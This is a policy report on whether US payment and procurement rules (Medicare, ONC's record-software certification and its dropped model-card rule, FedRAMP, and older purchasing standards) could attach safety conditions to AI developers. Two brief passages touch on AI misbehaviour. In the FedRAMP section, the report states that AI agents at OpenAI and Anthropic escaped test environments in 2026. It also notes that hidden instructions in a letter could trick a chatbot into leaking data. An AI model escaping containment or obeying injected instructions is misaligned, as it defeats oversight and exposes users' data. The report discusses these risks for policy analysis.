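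The criteria were public and outsiders ran the tests, so any hospital could see what a certificate was supposed to mean. But the checking was weak because a company that knows the exact test can build its software to pass it. eClinicalWorks did not need a separate product for the government if it could sell all its customers software that worked properly only during testing.

The programme has lasted through several changes of administration because Congress wrote it into law and HHS put the details into regulations, but the condition it attaches to payment is now getting weaker. In December 2025 ONC proposed to remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria, arguing in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* that products on the market already had many of the required functions. The final rule, published in October 2026, removes 14 criteria and revises seven, according to *ONC cuts health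 IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). It drops the requirement for "model cards" describing AI tools inside record software, and takes effect on 28 December 2026.

Software companies have mixed interests in the cuts to the criteria. Their trade group, the EHR Association (2026), was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of the group's recommendations and had dropped or postponed some of its original proposals, including changes to the information-blocking rules. Established companies have less reason to want all the old criteria gone, because they have already paid to meet them. ONC expects the cuts to make it easier for new competitors to enter the market.

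An AI scheme that copied HITECH would need a payer that funds nearly every customer. More than four in five hospitals in the adoption study could earn HITECH payments, but federal agencies provide only a small share of most leading AI developers' revenue. HITECH also offered new money to customers who had been slow to buy, whereas companies are already buying AI without a subsidy. To get the same leverage over AI, a government would have to attach its condition to money that customers already depend on, as Medicare did with its cuts after 2015. That is plausible in hospitals, where public programmes pay many of the bills, but much less so in banking or software.

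It would also need to tell developers what the test measures while keeping the specific questions secret and changing them often, so that nobody can prepare the answers in advance. The tester would have to test again after issuing the certificate, because Practice Fusion allegedly switched off one feature between tests, and AI developers replace or modify whole models several times a year.

The False Claims Act would add a threat only if a customer's claim for payment rested on a statement about the AI model that could be plainly false, such as "This software can retrieve any drug code." Experts can disagree in good faith about whether a model is safe, so a scheme would do better to certify narrower facts, for example that a named laboratory tested whether the version now on sale can help with biological weapons, and that the developer gave the laboratory every result it asked for.

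## Do health-care payment rules reach AI developers now?

American hospitals use AI to draft notes, flag patients whose condition is getting worse and suggest diagnoses, and public programmes pay many of their bills. Health care is therefore an obvious place to attach a safety condition to AI. However, the rules in force mostly bind hospitals, insurers and health-software companies, and do not reach the company that trained the underlying model.

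### How Medicare pays for AI

Hospitals get no extra payment for using most AI tools. Medicare pays a fixed amount for most inpatient stays, based largely on the diagnosis, and treats software as part of a hospital's running costs. A hospital that buys an AI note-writer has to recover the cost elsewhere, for example by saving staff time. Because Medicare never decides whether to pay for the note-writer, it has no payment for that tool that it could attach a condition to.

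A few tools do earn separate payments. Since 2021 doctors have had a billing code for software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading them. Hospitals can also claim a *new technology add-on payment*, a temporary supplement for costly new products. Viz.ai's software, which alerts specialists to suspected strokes on brain scans, qualified for one in 2020. Both kinds of payment go to products with a narrow medical purpose.

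Medicare is also trying to pay more for results. CMS, which runs Medicare, issued its rule on doctors' pay for 2027 on 4 November 2026. CMS says the rule will move the programme towards prevention, primary care and accountable care, in which groups of doctors and hospitals share the savings if they keep their patients' costs down (Landi, 2026, *CMS finalizes steeper Medicare physician pay cuts for 2027*). ACCESS, a ten-year test that CMS announced in December 2025, goes further by tying payments for technology-supported care of chronic illness to improvements in measures such as blood pressure. A payer that rewards results can leave the choice of technology to the provider. It then learns whether patients' blood pressure fell, but not how any AI model used in their care was tested.

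### Where a safety condition could attach

Before Medicare pays separately for a service, it must accept the service as "reasonable and necessary" for the patient. This *coverage decision* can carry conditions, such as a requirement that patients take part in a study. The decision formally binds the doctor or hospital that sends the bill, but in practice the tool's maker has to produce the evidence. Medicare can also aim payment rules at suppliers. Landi reports that the 2027 rule goes ahead with restrictions on outside companies that supply remote patient monitoring, although CMS dropped its plan to apply them immediately. None of these rules apply to the note-writer, because nobody bills for it.

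Hospitals have much more at stake in the *conditions of participation*, which they must meet to treat Medicare patients. The conditions require a hospital to run a quality-improvement programme and keep accurate records, and they make its governing body answerable for contractors' services. These requirements apply when a hospital uses AI, but they don't set a standard for building or testing a model.

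Many hospitals show that they meet the conditions by earning accreditation from a private body, most often the Joint Commission. In September 2025 the commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies, published guidance on AI. It advises hospitals to set up oversight of their AI tools, protect patients' data, check for bias, train staff, monitor the tools after installation, report safety problems confidentially and ask vendors how they tested their products. A hospital can keep its accreditation without following the guidance. Accreditors could eventually make it a requirement, as happened with FedRAMP, which also began as guidance, but the requirement would apply to hospitals rather than AI developers.

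Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act also bars recipients of federal health money from discriminating. Providers must make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use factors such as race, sex, age or disability (California Department of Justice, 2026).

About half of Medicare beneficiaries get their cover from private insurers through Medicare Advantage. Since 2024 these insurers have had to follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria, consider each patient's circumstances and have a qualified health professional review any refusal on medical grounds. An algorithm may assist, but the insurer remains responsible for the decision, whoever built the software. CMS proposed explicit limits on insurers' use of AI in November 2024, then left them out of the final rule in April 2025.

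The government now buys such software itself for traditional Medicare. Its WISeR pilot uses AI companies in six states to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. In the pilot's first three months, CMS sent compliance demands, which it did not announce, to four of the six companies over late decisions, apparently inaccurate denials and a provider website that was not ready.

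In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest, so the reviewers approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. Their review is important because the companies are paid partly from the savings on refused care. CMS could demand the records and press the companies to improve because it is their direct customer, but it has no such contract with the maker of a hospital's AI note-writing tool.

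### The model-card rule

The federal rule that came closest to reaching frontier developers changed the certification of health record software. ONC (2024) published it in January 2024 as part of a larger rule known as HTI-1. By then, more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors used certified software, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

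The rule applied to *predictive decision support interventions*. These are technologies that learn relationships from training data and support a decision by producing a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. From January 2025, certified software that came with such a tool had to give users access to 31 facts about it, together known as a *model card*. They included:

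- who built the tool and who paid for it;
- what it produces, and for which patients;
- known risks and uses to avoid;
- how the developer chose the training data, and whether the data represented the patients;
- how well the tool performed, including on data from elsewhere;
- how often the developer would check and update it.

The software company also had to analyse each tool's risks, from safety and fairness to privacy, and take steps to reduce them.

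The California letter gives an example of a fault that a card could expose. Researchers reported in *Science* in 2019 that an algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to pick patients for extra care was far less likely to choose Black patients. It used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for medical need, and Black patients' costs were lower because they had less access to care. A card stating what the tool predicted would have let a careful buyer notice that it was measuring spending rather than illness.

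Checks on the cards were weak. According to ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024), a guide to the rule, a software company attested that it complied, and the certifier checked only that it had attested. This was a weaker check than the test eClinicalWorks had rigged. ONC set no specific measures of accuracy or fairness, and each company decided whether its tool fell under the definition. A company could enter "Unknown" for a fact it couldn't find after a proper effort.

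### From the hospital back to the frontier developer

Suppose a hospital's record software includes an assistant that reads a patient's chart, drafts the discharge note and suggests follow-up tests. The software vendor built the assistant on a frontier developer's general-purpose model, which the assistant accesses over the internet.

Medicare pays the hospital a fixed amount for the patient's stay and can cut its payments if the hospital does not use certified record software. If the AI assistant invents an allergy and a doctor signs the note, the hospital is responsible for the error under its quality and record-keeping duties. The hospital has no duty to find out how the frontier developer trained or tested the model.

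The record company might decide that its note-drafting feature needs no model card, because drafting a note may not count as a prediction or recommendation. The feature that suggests follow-up tests is much harder to exclude. Under HTI-1 the company would have to provide a model card for that feature even though someone else trained the model, because ONC counts a tool as "supplied" by the company that includes it in its product.

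To complete the card, the record company needs facts that only the frontier developer has, such as how it selected the training data and which groups of people the data represent. The record company can ask for these facts, but the rule gives it no power to make the developer answer. ONC classes the developer as an "other party", a category that includes anyone who builds a model that a tool relies on. If the developer declines, the record company enters "Unknown". The record company also does not have to review the developer's risk management. Federal rules require nothing more, so anything further depends on the contract between the two companies.

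The duty is even narrower if the hospital itself connects the general-purpose model to its records. ONC does not require the record company to describe a tool that the company did not supply, even if the results appear on the same screen. The company only has to provide blank fields that the hospital can fill in. Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Regulation of Certain AI* likewise says that the rule covers ChatGPT only when a certified software company offers it.

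Health-care privacy law can reach further down the supply chain. Under HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, a company that handles patient data for a hospital must protect the data and require its subcontractors to do the same. A frontier developer that processes the chart on its own servers would normally count as a subcontractor. If the health-record company runs the model through a cloud provider and the developer never receives the data, the obligation applies to the cloud provider but not to the developer. In either case, the obligation covers only how a company handles patient data, so compliance gives the buyer no evidence about the model's safety.

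### Why ONC dropped the model cards

ONC proposed removing the model-card requirement less than a year after it took effect, and the final rule, HTI-5, ends it on 28 December 2026. The rule also removes the duties to manage predictive tools' risks and to keep that work up to date (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). ONC kept a narrower set of requirements for decision support, along with the core privacy and security criteria. The whole rule is estimated to save about $108 million a year, and removing the model cards accounts for only part of that.

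The agency mainly argued that nobody used the cards. It said most clinicians lacked the time or technical background, and that it had found no public evidence of any doctor, nurse or administrator opening one. It also said that the expected savings had not appeared, that competitors outside the certification programme did not have to provide the cards, and that lighter rules would encourage innovation. In the final rule it added that algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the anti-discrimination rule.

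Most public comments on the model cards opposed removing them. Nonalgorithmic argues that clinicians were never the main readers. A hospital's purchasing and safety teams could use a card to decide whether to buy a tool, and later to compare its performance with the vendor's promises. The FDA also does not review many of the decision-support tools inside record software.

California's evidence supports this view of who needed the cards. When the state's attorney general began asking hospitals about their algorithms in 2022, many said they relied on vendors' assurances that the tools were fair and generally could not see how the models worked. The letter also cites a 2025 survey by CHAI, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important. The survey probably overstates demand, because CHAI's members chose to join a group that promotes responsible AI. It also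 measures what people say they want, whereas ONC's complaint was that they did not use the information they had.

ONC's evidence for removing the cards is not strong either. Researchers had less than a year to study them before the agency proposed to drop them, and when a purchasing team reads a card, there is no public record of it. The case for keeping the cards would have been stronger if they had been harder to fill with "Unknown".

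Hospitals can still demand the same 31 facts in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large hospital group may get them, but a small hospital will probably have to accept whatever the health-record company provides. The health-record company will also have one less reason to press the frontier developer for answers.

### Could health-care rules change how a model is trained?

The rules now have very little effect on how frontier developers train their models. A developer sells the same model to banks, software firms and hospitals, and would not retrain it so that one health-record company could complete a form. The rules can influence testing more easily. A developer can run its model on a set of medical questions, publish the results and give the same document to every health-care customer. If enough customers ask, this would take less work than answering each one separately.

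CMS could create that demand by making it a condition of participation in Medicare that hospitals use AI tools only if an independent assessor has tested the underlying model. Few hospitals could afford to give up Medicare, so they would press their electronic health record vendors, which would press the developers. A developer that refused would risk losing most of the American hospital market. But hospitals would be penalized for a supplier's failure, so they would probably fight the rule.

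The legal basis for these conditions also limits what they could cover, because Congress allowed the health department to set them for the health and safety of a hospital's own patients. Tests for wrong doses, missed diagnoses or biased advice fit that purpose. A test of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon would be much harder to justify, and using a hospital rule against risks that arise before any sale would be harder still.

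## What did FedRAMP do to cloud security?

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) reaches AI developers directly, whereas Medicare's rules reach them only through hospitals and the companies that supply hospitals' software. A chatbot that runs on its maker's servers is a cloud service, and with few exceptions, federal agencies may use only cloud services that have passed a FedRAMP security review. The programme began in 2011, so its record with suppliers long predates today's AI products.

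### From a memo to a statute

In 2010 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets rules for federal agencies, told agencies to move their computing to the cloud where feasible. At first each agency vetted cloud suppliers for itself, and agencies sometimes read the same security requirements differently, according to the investigative news organisation ProPublica. In December 2011 an OMB memo required agencies to use a shared process, FedRAMP, so that one review could serve the whole government. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs FedRAMP, which opened in June 2012.

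The memo bound agencies, which had two years to bring the services they already used into compliance. It required nothing of cloud companies without federal customers, but companies that wanted federal customers had to comply in practice. The Pentagon also required its contractors to use cloud products that met FedRAMP standards, so a company selling email to an aircraft maker with Pentagon contracts might have to meet them too.

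Congress put FedRAMP into law in December 2022. The FedRAMP Authorization Act set up a new governing board and told GSA to automate the reviews, according to *Cloud Security* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The Act changed little for suppliers, because agencies already had to use FedRAMP. Its main effect was to make the programme harder to abolish, since a later administration could no longer do so just by withdrawing a memo.

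### How a service gets approved

Suppose a small company sells online software for scheduling building inspections and wants federal customers. Under the original process, which GAO describes in detail, it would take these steps:

1. **Choose a control baseline.** The company works out how much harm a breach could do: limited (low impact), serious (moderate) or severe (high). Each level has its own list of required security controls. In April 2023 about three-quarters of the authorisations in use were for moderate services.
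2. **Find a sponsor.** An agency that wants the software agrees to review it. A board of officials from the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and GSA also reviewed a few services itself.
3. **Hire an assessor.** The company writes a plan describing its controls. It then pays an accredited private firm to assess them and report any weaknesses, and sets out how it will fix them.
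4. **Win the agency's approval.** The agency studies the documents and, if it accepts the remaining risk, issues an "authority to operate".
5. **Pass FedRAMP's own review.** FedRAMP checks the documents and marks the service as authorised on its public Marketplace.
6. **Keep reporting.** The company sends its government customers regular security reports, such as scans for vulnerabilities, and the assessor returns periodically.

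A second agency can then rely on the same documents and issue its own approval without repeating the assessment. This reuse makes the condition worth meeting. In April 2023 the 24 largest agencies were using FedRAMP authorisations in 1,478 cases, but only 300 services had one, so each service had on average about five of those agencies as customers. GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019) found that use had grown from 390 in June 2017 to 926 in July 2019.

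### Cost, delay and unauthorised services

GAO asked 13 suppliers what authorisation had cost them. Eight gave estimates, which ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million and averaged about $1.5 million. The figures are rough because suppliers counted different things. One supplier's estimate of $367,000 included only the assessor's fee, while a small business's $3 million also included staff, contractors and changes to its systems. Most sponsoring agencies estimated their own costs at $69,000 to $400,000 per service.

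A company with $1 million a year in federal sales and a 50% profit margin would need three years to earn back a cost of $1.5 million. For Anthropic, even the highest cost estimate is less than 1% of the public-sector sales it had expected for 2026. The cost therefore favours large suppliers, as did the need for a sponsor. Suppliers told GAO that agencies wanted to use their products but did not want to pay for the review.

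The process was also slow. FedRAMP (2025) admitted that it had been "operating in crisis" in late 2024. The final review could take one to two years, and a newcomer could expect the whole process to take two to three. Just over 350 services had completed it in 13 years.

Some agencies used cloud services that FedRAMP had not authorised. In 2019 GAO found that 15 of 24 agencies did not always use the programme. One of them used 90 unauthorised services and the other 14 used 157 between them, according to Nextgov's *Audit* (2019). Nine agencies still reported unauthorised services in late 2022, including GSA, which runs FedRAMP. Officials said that some of these services met special needs or predated the programme. GAO partly blamed OMB, which had told agencies to use FedRAMP but did not adequately check whether they did. A supplier has less reason to pay for a review if it can win federal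 customers without one.

### Is the government's cloud safer?

FedRAMP made companies change their systems. Eight of the suppliers GAO questioned described costly changes to meet the requirements, and two had to alter how they encrypted data. These are real security measures that the companies might not have taken otherwise.

Other customers probably gained less. Four suppliers told GAO that they had to run functions such as vulnerability management twice, once for commercial customers and once for the government. FedRAMP says that nearly every service it authorised in fiscal years 2023 and 2024 was a government-focused version, and that these versions were worse and more expensive than the commercial originals. FedRAMP had a motive to criticise the old process, because it was promoting a replacement, but the suppliers' accounts are consistent with its claim. In the model of the supplier's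 choice, a separate version was cheaper than a company-wide change, so FedRAMP produced less spillover than the federal accessibility rules.

Nobody can say with confidence whether FedRAMP reduced break-ins. GAO's audits count authorisations and check whether agencies follow procedures, but they do not compare break-in rates for authorised and unauthorised services. FedRAMP has no comparison group like the ineligible hospitals in the study of electronic health records, because the requirement covers all agencies and OMB's records of the unauthorised services they use are incomplete.

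Authorisation does not guarantee safety. In 2023 Chinese state hackers broke into GCC, a Microsoft cloud product for governments that FedRAMP had authorised, and stole emails from the commerce secretary and other senior officials. The case does not prove that the reviews were useless, because an unreviewed product might have done worse.

The evidence on monitoring after approval is more discouraging. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) examined eight cloud systems at four agencies, and the agencies had fully carried out continuous monitoring for only three. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, could not show that it collected or reviewed activity logs for either of its two systems. Eight systems are too few to represent the whole government, but GAO had found similar gaps at four other agencies in 2023.

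In late 2025, FedRAMP tried to contact suppliers about an emergency order from the government's cybersecurity agency. The messages "systematically failed" to reach them because the suppliers had neglected their inboxes, according to FedRAMP (2026). Suppliers must now receive and deal with such messages to keep their certification, and FedRAMP runs quarterly tests.

### The approval of Microsoft's government cloud

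In March 2026 ProPublica described how FedRAMP came to authorise GCC High, a Microsoft suite for sensitive government data that includes email and the Teams meeting software. Its reporters used internal documents and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors, some of them anonymous.

The Justice Department approved Microsoft's GCC High for its own use in early 2020 and sent it to FedRAMP for the final review. FedRAMP's reviewers asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where the system encrypted data as it moved between servers. The reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely provided this information, but Microsoft's answers never had enough detail. In October 2023, after 480 hours of review, FedRAMP ended the talks and told Microsoft it would have to start again.

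By then other agencies and defence contractors were using GCC High, because the rules let agencies adopt a product during its review. The Justice Department, which could not easily give the product up, pressed FedRAMP to approve it.

A new FedRAMP director restarted the review in 2024 with a different team, which set the diagrams aside and looked at other evidence. The team reviewed only two of the suite's many services and found problems with how promptly Microsoft fixed vulnerabilities. It reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". It still favoured approval with conditions, because a refusal would affect agencies that already relied on the product. FedRAMP authorised GCC High on 26 December 2024 and attached a report on its deficiencies.

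Microsoft says it supplied comprehensive documentation, fixed problems where possible and has met the conditions. It also says FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams, so suppliers had to guess how much detail to give. That is a fair complaint about a process that relied heavily on documents, but it does not explain the second team's findings about vulnerabilities. When ProPublica read those findings to John Bergin, who had represented Microsoft in the talks, he called them "pretty damning".

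FedRAMP was in much the same position with GCC High as the Pentagon was with Claude, and had made its position worse by letting agencies adopt the product before it was vetted. A time limit on the use of unapproved products would have forced a decision while few agencies depended on GCC High.

The case also raised questions about the independence of assessors, because suppliers choose and pay them. A former reviewer told ProPublica that Microsoft's two assessment firms, Coalfire and Kratos, had privately admitted to FedRAMP that they could not get the information they needed for a proper assessment. Kratos says that it would never approve a product it could not fully vet, and that Microsoft submitted all the required diagrams. GSA says the payment arrangement creates no inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet professional standards. FedRAMP can discipline assessors, and it put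 Kratos on a corrective plan that could have ended in the loss of its accreditation.

An honest assessor can still be misled. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced charges against a former employee of the consulting firm Accenture. It alleges that she hid weaknesses in a cloud platform from assessors and told colleagues to conceal its true state during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty. Accenture, which has not been charged, says it reported the matter itself.

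### FedRAMP 20x and the priority for AI

In March 2025 GSA announced a redesign called FedRAMP 20x. Under the older route, known as Rev5, suppliers described their security in long documents, and FedRAMP calls that route a one-time check based mainly on filed paperwork. Under 20x, suppliers must meet "Key Security Indicators", which measure results, and their systems must automatically produce much of the evidence and keep it up to date. This should make outdated documents less of a problem, but suppliers still run the tools that produce the evidence, so someone independent has to check that the tools measure the right things.

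The redesign also makes it easier for small suppliers to enter the market. According to FedRAMP (2026), a company can earn the new entry-level certificate, Class A, with an existing SOC 2 Type II report, a common private audit of a company's security controls. Once it has a federal customer, it has 12 months to begin moving to a higher class. Classes B, C and D correspond roughly to the old low, moderate and high levels. The official term is now "certification" instead of "authorisation".

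Reviews have become much faster, even on the older Rev5 route. FedRAMP issued 131 Rev5 authorisations in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, up from an average of about 27 a year, and cut its final review to under 30 days. Much of the increase came from clearing a backlog of nearly 90 services. Reviewers had also begun to check only whether agencies had enough information to judge the risk for themselves, rather than trying to remove all risk.

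This works only if agencies have people who can make that judgment, and GAO's findings on monitoring give reason to doubt that they do. FedRAMP itself has about two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade, after the Trump administration's cuts. Former employees told ProPublica that it had become little more than a rubber stamp. GSA says that oversight is stronger than before, and that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough". OMB's 2024 guidance had called for a programme with enough expertise to check suppliers' claims. The statute has kept FedRAMP running through a change of administration, but it has not determined how thoroughly reviewers examine cloud services.

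In August 2025, FedRAMP published criteria for moving AI products up the queue. ChatGPT joined the priority list in September, according to FedRAMP's (2026) change log. The pilot for moderate services, which ran from November 2025 to March 2026, was open to prioritised AI products, companies that had passed the first pilot and a few critical security tools. It drew 14 qualifying submissions, according to FedRAMP (2026).

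In late October or early November 2026 Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, became the first company to earn a full Class C certificate under the new rules. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA and the Department of Agriculture can now use Perplexity's products. ChatGPT has a Class C certificate from the pilot, and Google's Gemini for Government has a Class B certificate. Nearly 100 more products are going through the certification process, including at least one from Anthropic.

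FedRAMP says agencies already use the pilot products widely but admits it lacks the data to show this. The older Rev5 route remains open until June 2027, according to FedScoop, and the law firm Crowell & Moring expects Rev5 authorisations to lapse by the end of 2028 (*Time for a Change*, 2026). It is too early to know whether products certified under 20x are any safer.

### What a certificate covers in an AI product

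FedRAMP limits its reviews to systems that can directly affect customers' information. If an agency uses a chatbot to summarise letters from citizens, the review covers the servers that store and process the letters, who can log in to them, how the supplier encrypts the data and how quickly it fixes vulnerabilities. It also considers outside services that handle the letters.

The scope rule gives reviewers no reason to examine the model's general behaviour. The product could be certified even if its summaries were inaccurate or biased, or if the model would help someone write malware or make a pathogen. Hidden instructions in a letter are harder to classify, because they could trick the model into sending other people's letters to an attacker. That would directly affect customers' information, so an assessor could reasonably test for it.

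A FedRAMP review also leaves out much of what happens inside a frontier developer. It may help protect the copy of the model's weights on the servers that run the chatbot, but not copies on research machines that hold no customer data. For the same reason, it would probably not have covered the test environments that AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of in the summer of 2026.

A certificate also stays valid when the product changes. OMB's 2024 guidance says suppliers should be able to make changes without getting approval for each one, so that government customers do not fall behind commercial ones. A developer could presumably replace the model behind a certified chatbot if it followed the rules on notifying agencies. The security controls might stay the same even if the new model was much better at hacking.

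FedRAMP now gives buyers more information about their suppliers' suppliers. Since November 2026, each product's Marketplace page has listed the outside services it depends on and whether they have FedRAMP certificates. In the letter-sorting example, the agency should be able to see which developer's model the integrator uses, and could ask for a certified one. To find out how that model behaves, the agency would need other sources, such as tests by the Commerce Department's CAISI or terms in its own contract.

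Tillipman acknowledges that reviewing a cloud service differs from assessing a frontier model, but she expects model assessments to go from guidance to requirement, as FedRAMP did. She points out that FedRAMP developed around public requirements that suppliers and critics could read, whereas the benchmark in the June order is classified.

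## What have other US purchasing rules changed?

Federal agencies attached conditions to what they bought long before FedRAMP. Their rules on cars, computers, accessible technology, contractors' hiring and defence suppliers' networks had very different results. The best evidence comes from the hiring rule, because economists could compare workplaces it covered with workplaces it did not.

### Safety equipment in federally bought cars

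In August 1964 Congress barred the federal government from buying passenger vehicles that lacked the safety devices required by GSA, its purchasing agency. The law, *Public Law 88-515* (1964), gave GSA a year to publish standards and carmakers another year and 90 days to meet them. GSA's Federal Supply Service issued *Standard safety devices for automotive vehicles* (1965), which took effect on 28 September 1966, in time for the 1967 models. Its 17 requirements included dual brakes, padded dashboards, seat belt anchorages, and steering columns that absorb the impact of the driver's chest. They applied only to government purchases, and officials could check many of them by looking at the car.

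GSA asked for little that carmakers could not already supply. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader complained that GSA let company engineers comment on the draft until it went to print, and that the final list mostly endorsed safety options already on sale. British evidence gives him some support. By October 1966 GSA's list had grown to 26 features, most of them already compulsory in Britain or common in British-built cars, according to Hansard (1966), the record of parliamentary debates.

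The features still spread quickly. Time's *The Safety Lines* reported that almost all 1967 models had dual brakes, collapsible steering columns and extra padding as standard, although no federal law required them on ordinary cars until the 1968 models. The model of the supplier's choice predicts this spread, because fitting one steering column to government cars and another to the rest would be expensive. But carmakers had other reasons to add the features. The Senate had been holding hearings on car safety since March 1965, Nader's public fight with General Motors had drawn attention to it, and the industry expected a general law.

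That law, U.S. Congress' *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966* (1966), dates from 9 September 1966 and let regulators set mandatory standards for every new car. The new safety agency had little time to write its first standards, so it borrowed heavily from GSA's. *An Analysis of Industry Responses to Federal Regulations in Safety Requirements* (Bunch and Kubacki, 1978) lists 22 original passenger-car standards, 16 of which drew on GSA's. The purchasing rule's most lasting effect may have been to give regulators a draft that carmakers already knew how to meet.

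The cars did become safer. GAO studied crash records from North Carolina and New York and found 15–25% fewer deaths and serious injuries in 1966–68 models than in older cars, and 25–30% fewer in 1969–70 models. Later models brought little further improvement. GAO estimated that the changes had saved roughly 28,000 lives by 1974.

The purchasing rule can explain only part of this. The 1966 models went on sale before GSA's standards took effect, and by then about 30 states had passed laws requiring front seat belts in new cars. Belts strongly affect these figures because GAO found that drivers who wore them were less than half as likely to die or suffer serious injury in a crash.

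Light trucks allow a rough comparison of the two rules, because GSA's standards covered the light trucks that the government bought, while the general mandate exempted trucks from some of its standards. GAO's *Unwarranted Delays by the Department of Transportation To Improve Light Truck Safety* (1978) found that cars had become noticeably safer since 1967 and light trucks had not. This suggests that the mandate did more than the purchasing rule could have done alone, although differences in how people use trucks and cars may also explain some of the gap.

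GSA's bargaining power had limits too. In early 1968 it requested bids on 3,177 sedans and received only one bid, from American Motors (Walberg, 1968, *Government's Costly Requirements for Its Own Cars Hindering Sales*). Congress had capped the price at $1,500 a car ten years earlier, while carmakers sold similar cars to dealers for more than $1,900. Safety equipment had raised costs, but the cap had not changed.

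The 1964 rule is still in force, as PolicyRisk's *Title 40, §17102* shows, but the mandate soon made it largely redundant. In *Roles of General Services Administration and Department of Transportation* (1970), the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, reviewed how the two agencies were working together. It recommended that GSA "again" write standards tougher than the legal minimum, which implies that GSA had stopped.

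### Energy Star computers

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched the voluntary Energy Star label in 1992. To earn it, a computer or monitor had to drop to 30 watts or less when idle. In April 1993 President Clinton ordered agencies to buy only personal computers, monitors and printers that met the standard, starting within 180 days (*Requiring Agencies To Purchase Energy Efficient Computer Equipment*, Federal Register, 1993). Suppliers had to ship machines with the power-saving feature switched on. Agency heads could exempt a purchase because of cost, availability or the agency's needs, but had to report the exemptions every year.

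By the end of 1994 more than 2,000 models qualified and every major manufacturer had joined, according to Energy Star's *Product Retrospective* (2012). EPA gives the order much of the credit, which is plausible because manufacturers had said their main obstacle was a lack of demand. One product specialist recalled that the marketing department had advised against adding low-power modes to the main product line. Once a company had designed a sleep mode, it had little reason to leave it out of the machines it sold to other customers, and the label showed those customers which machines had it.

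EPA was assessing its own programme, though, and had no comparison group. The label came out a year before the order, and laptop makers were already developing power-saving features to make batteries last longer. EPA's estimate that Energy Star office equipment has saved more than 500 billion kilowatt-hours depends on a guess about what manufacturers would have done without the programme.

For years manufacturers certified their own products for the Energy Star label. In 2010 GAO invented four companies and submitted 20 fictitious products with false energy claims. Energy Star certified 15 of them, including a petrol-powered alarm clock. Independent bodies began certifying products on 1 January 2011, as GAO later reported, almost 18 years after the government made the label a condition of its own purchases.

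Agencies did not follow the rule closely either. *A Review of Federal Agency Compliance with Energy-Efficient Procurement Laws* (Capanna, Devranoglu and Loper, 2008) examined 164 federal calls for bids on products with efficiency requirements and found that only 12 (7%) fully complied. Of 25 purchasing officials interviewed for the review, two knew the requirement in detail and accepted responsibility for it. The sample covered many kinds of product besides computers, and some agencies may have received efficient products without asking for them, because suppliers had by then widely adopted the standard.

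Clinton's order lasted six years. According to U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, a 1999 order revoked it but kept the duty to buy efficient products, and Congress made that duty law in 2005. Marshall (2026), in *EPA hands Energy Star to DOE*, reports that the Trump administration considered eliminating Energy Star before moving control of it to the Department of Energy. Congress nevertheless provided $33 million for the programme in the 2026 fiscal year, according to Alliance to Save Energy's *ENERGY STAR at the Crossroads*.

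### Technology that people with disabilities can use

Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to buy and use technology that is accessible to people with disabilities. Congress strengthened the law in 1998, and detailed standards took effect in 2001. A blind employee, for example, must be able to use a program with software that reads the screen aloud. Suppliers usually complete a standard form describing how accessible their product is, which is a kind of attestation. The legal duty falls on the agency, so an employee who cannot use the product can file a complaint against the agency or sue it.

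Tillipman says the change spread because one product is cheaper than two. That is plausible for software, but other pressures pushed in the same direction. Private customers could sue under the Americans with Disabilities Act, and the body that sets web standards had published accessibility guidelines in 1999. Nearly all large software companies sell to the government, so it is hard to find a comparison group that Section 508 did not affect.

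In its 2023 government-wide assessment, GSA found that agencies' own compliance was well below what the law requires, more than 20 years after the standards took effect. The requirement has survived five changes of president because it is a statute.

### Equal employment at federal contractors

President Johnson signed Executive Order 11246 in September 1965. It barred federal contractors from discriminating by race, religion or national origin, and a later order added sex. Larger contractors also had to write affirmative action plans, which compared their workforce with the people available for the jobs and set goals for closing gaps. The order generally covered all of a contractor's workplaces, including those that did no government work. A Labor Department office enforced the order through audits, but it audited only a small share of contractors each year and rarely barred one from federal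 work.

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 already banned discrimination by most sizeable employers, so a rise in the number of Black employees at contractors is weak evidence by itself that the order worked. In *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (2017), Conrad Miller estimated the order's effect using differences in when workplaces came under it and left it. Five years after a workplace first became subject to the order, the order had raised the Black share of its employees by an average of 0.8 percentage points. The share kept rising at a similar pace after the employer stopped being a contractor.

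Miller's explanation is that the order led employers to improve how they screened applicants, and that they kept the better methods. Once a company has paid to change how it recruits, it has no reason to change back. The effect on the whole economy is less certain, because some of the workers contractors hired would otherwise have worked for companies without contracts.

The order lasted almost 60 years. Officials in the Reagan administration tried to weaken it in the mid-1980s and gave up, partly because many large employers had built their personnel systems around it and did not want it changed. President Trump revoked it on 21 January 2025. Similar duties towards veterans and workers with disabilities remained because Congress had put those into statutes. Trump's order also used federal contracts for a different purpose, requiring contractors to certify that they run no diversity programmes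 that break anti-discrimination law and to accept that this statement is material under the False Claims Act.

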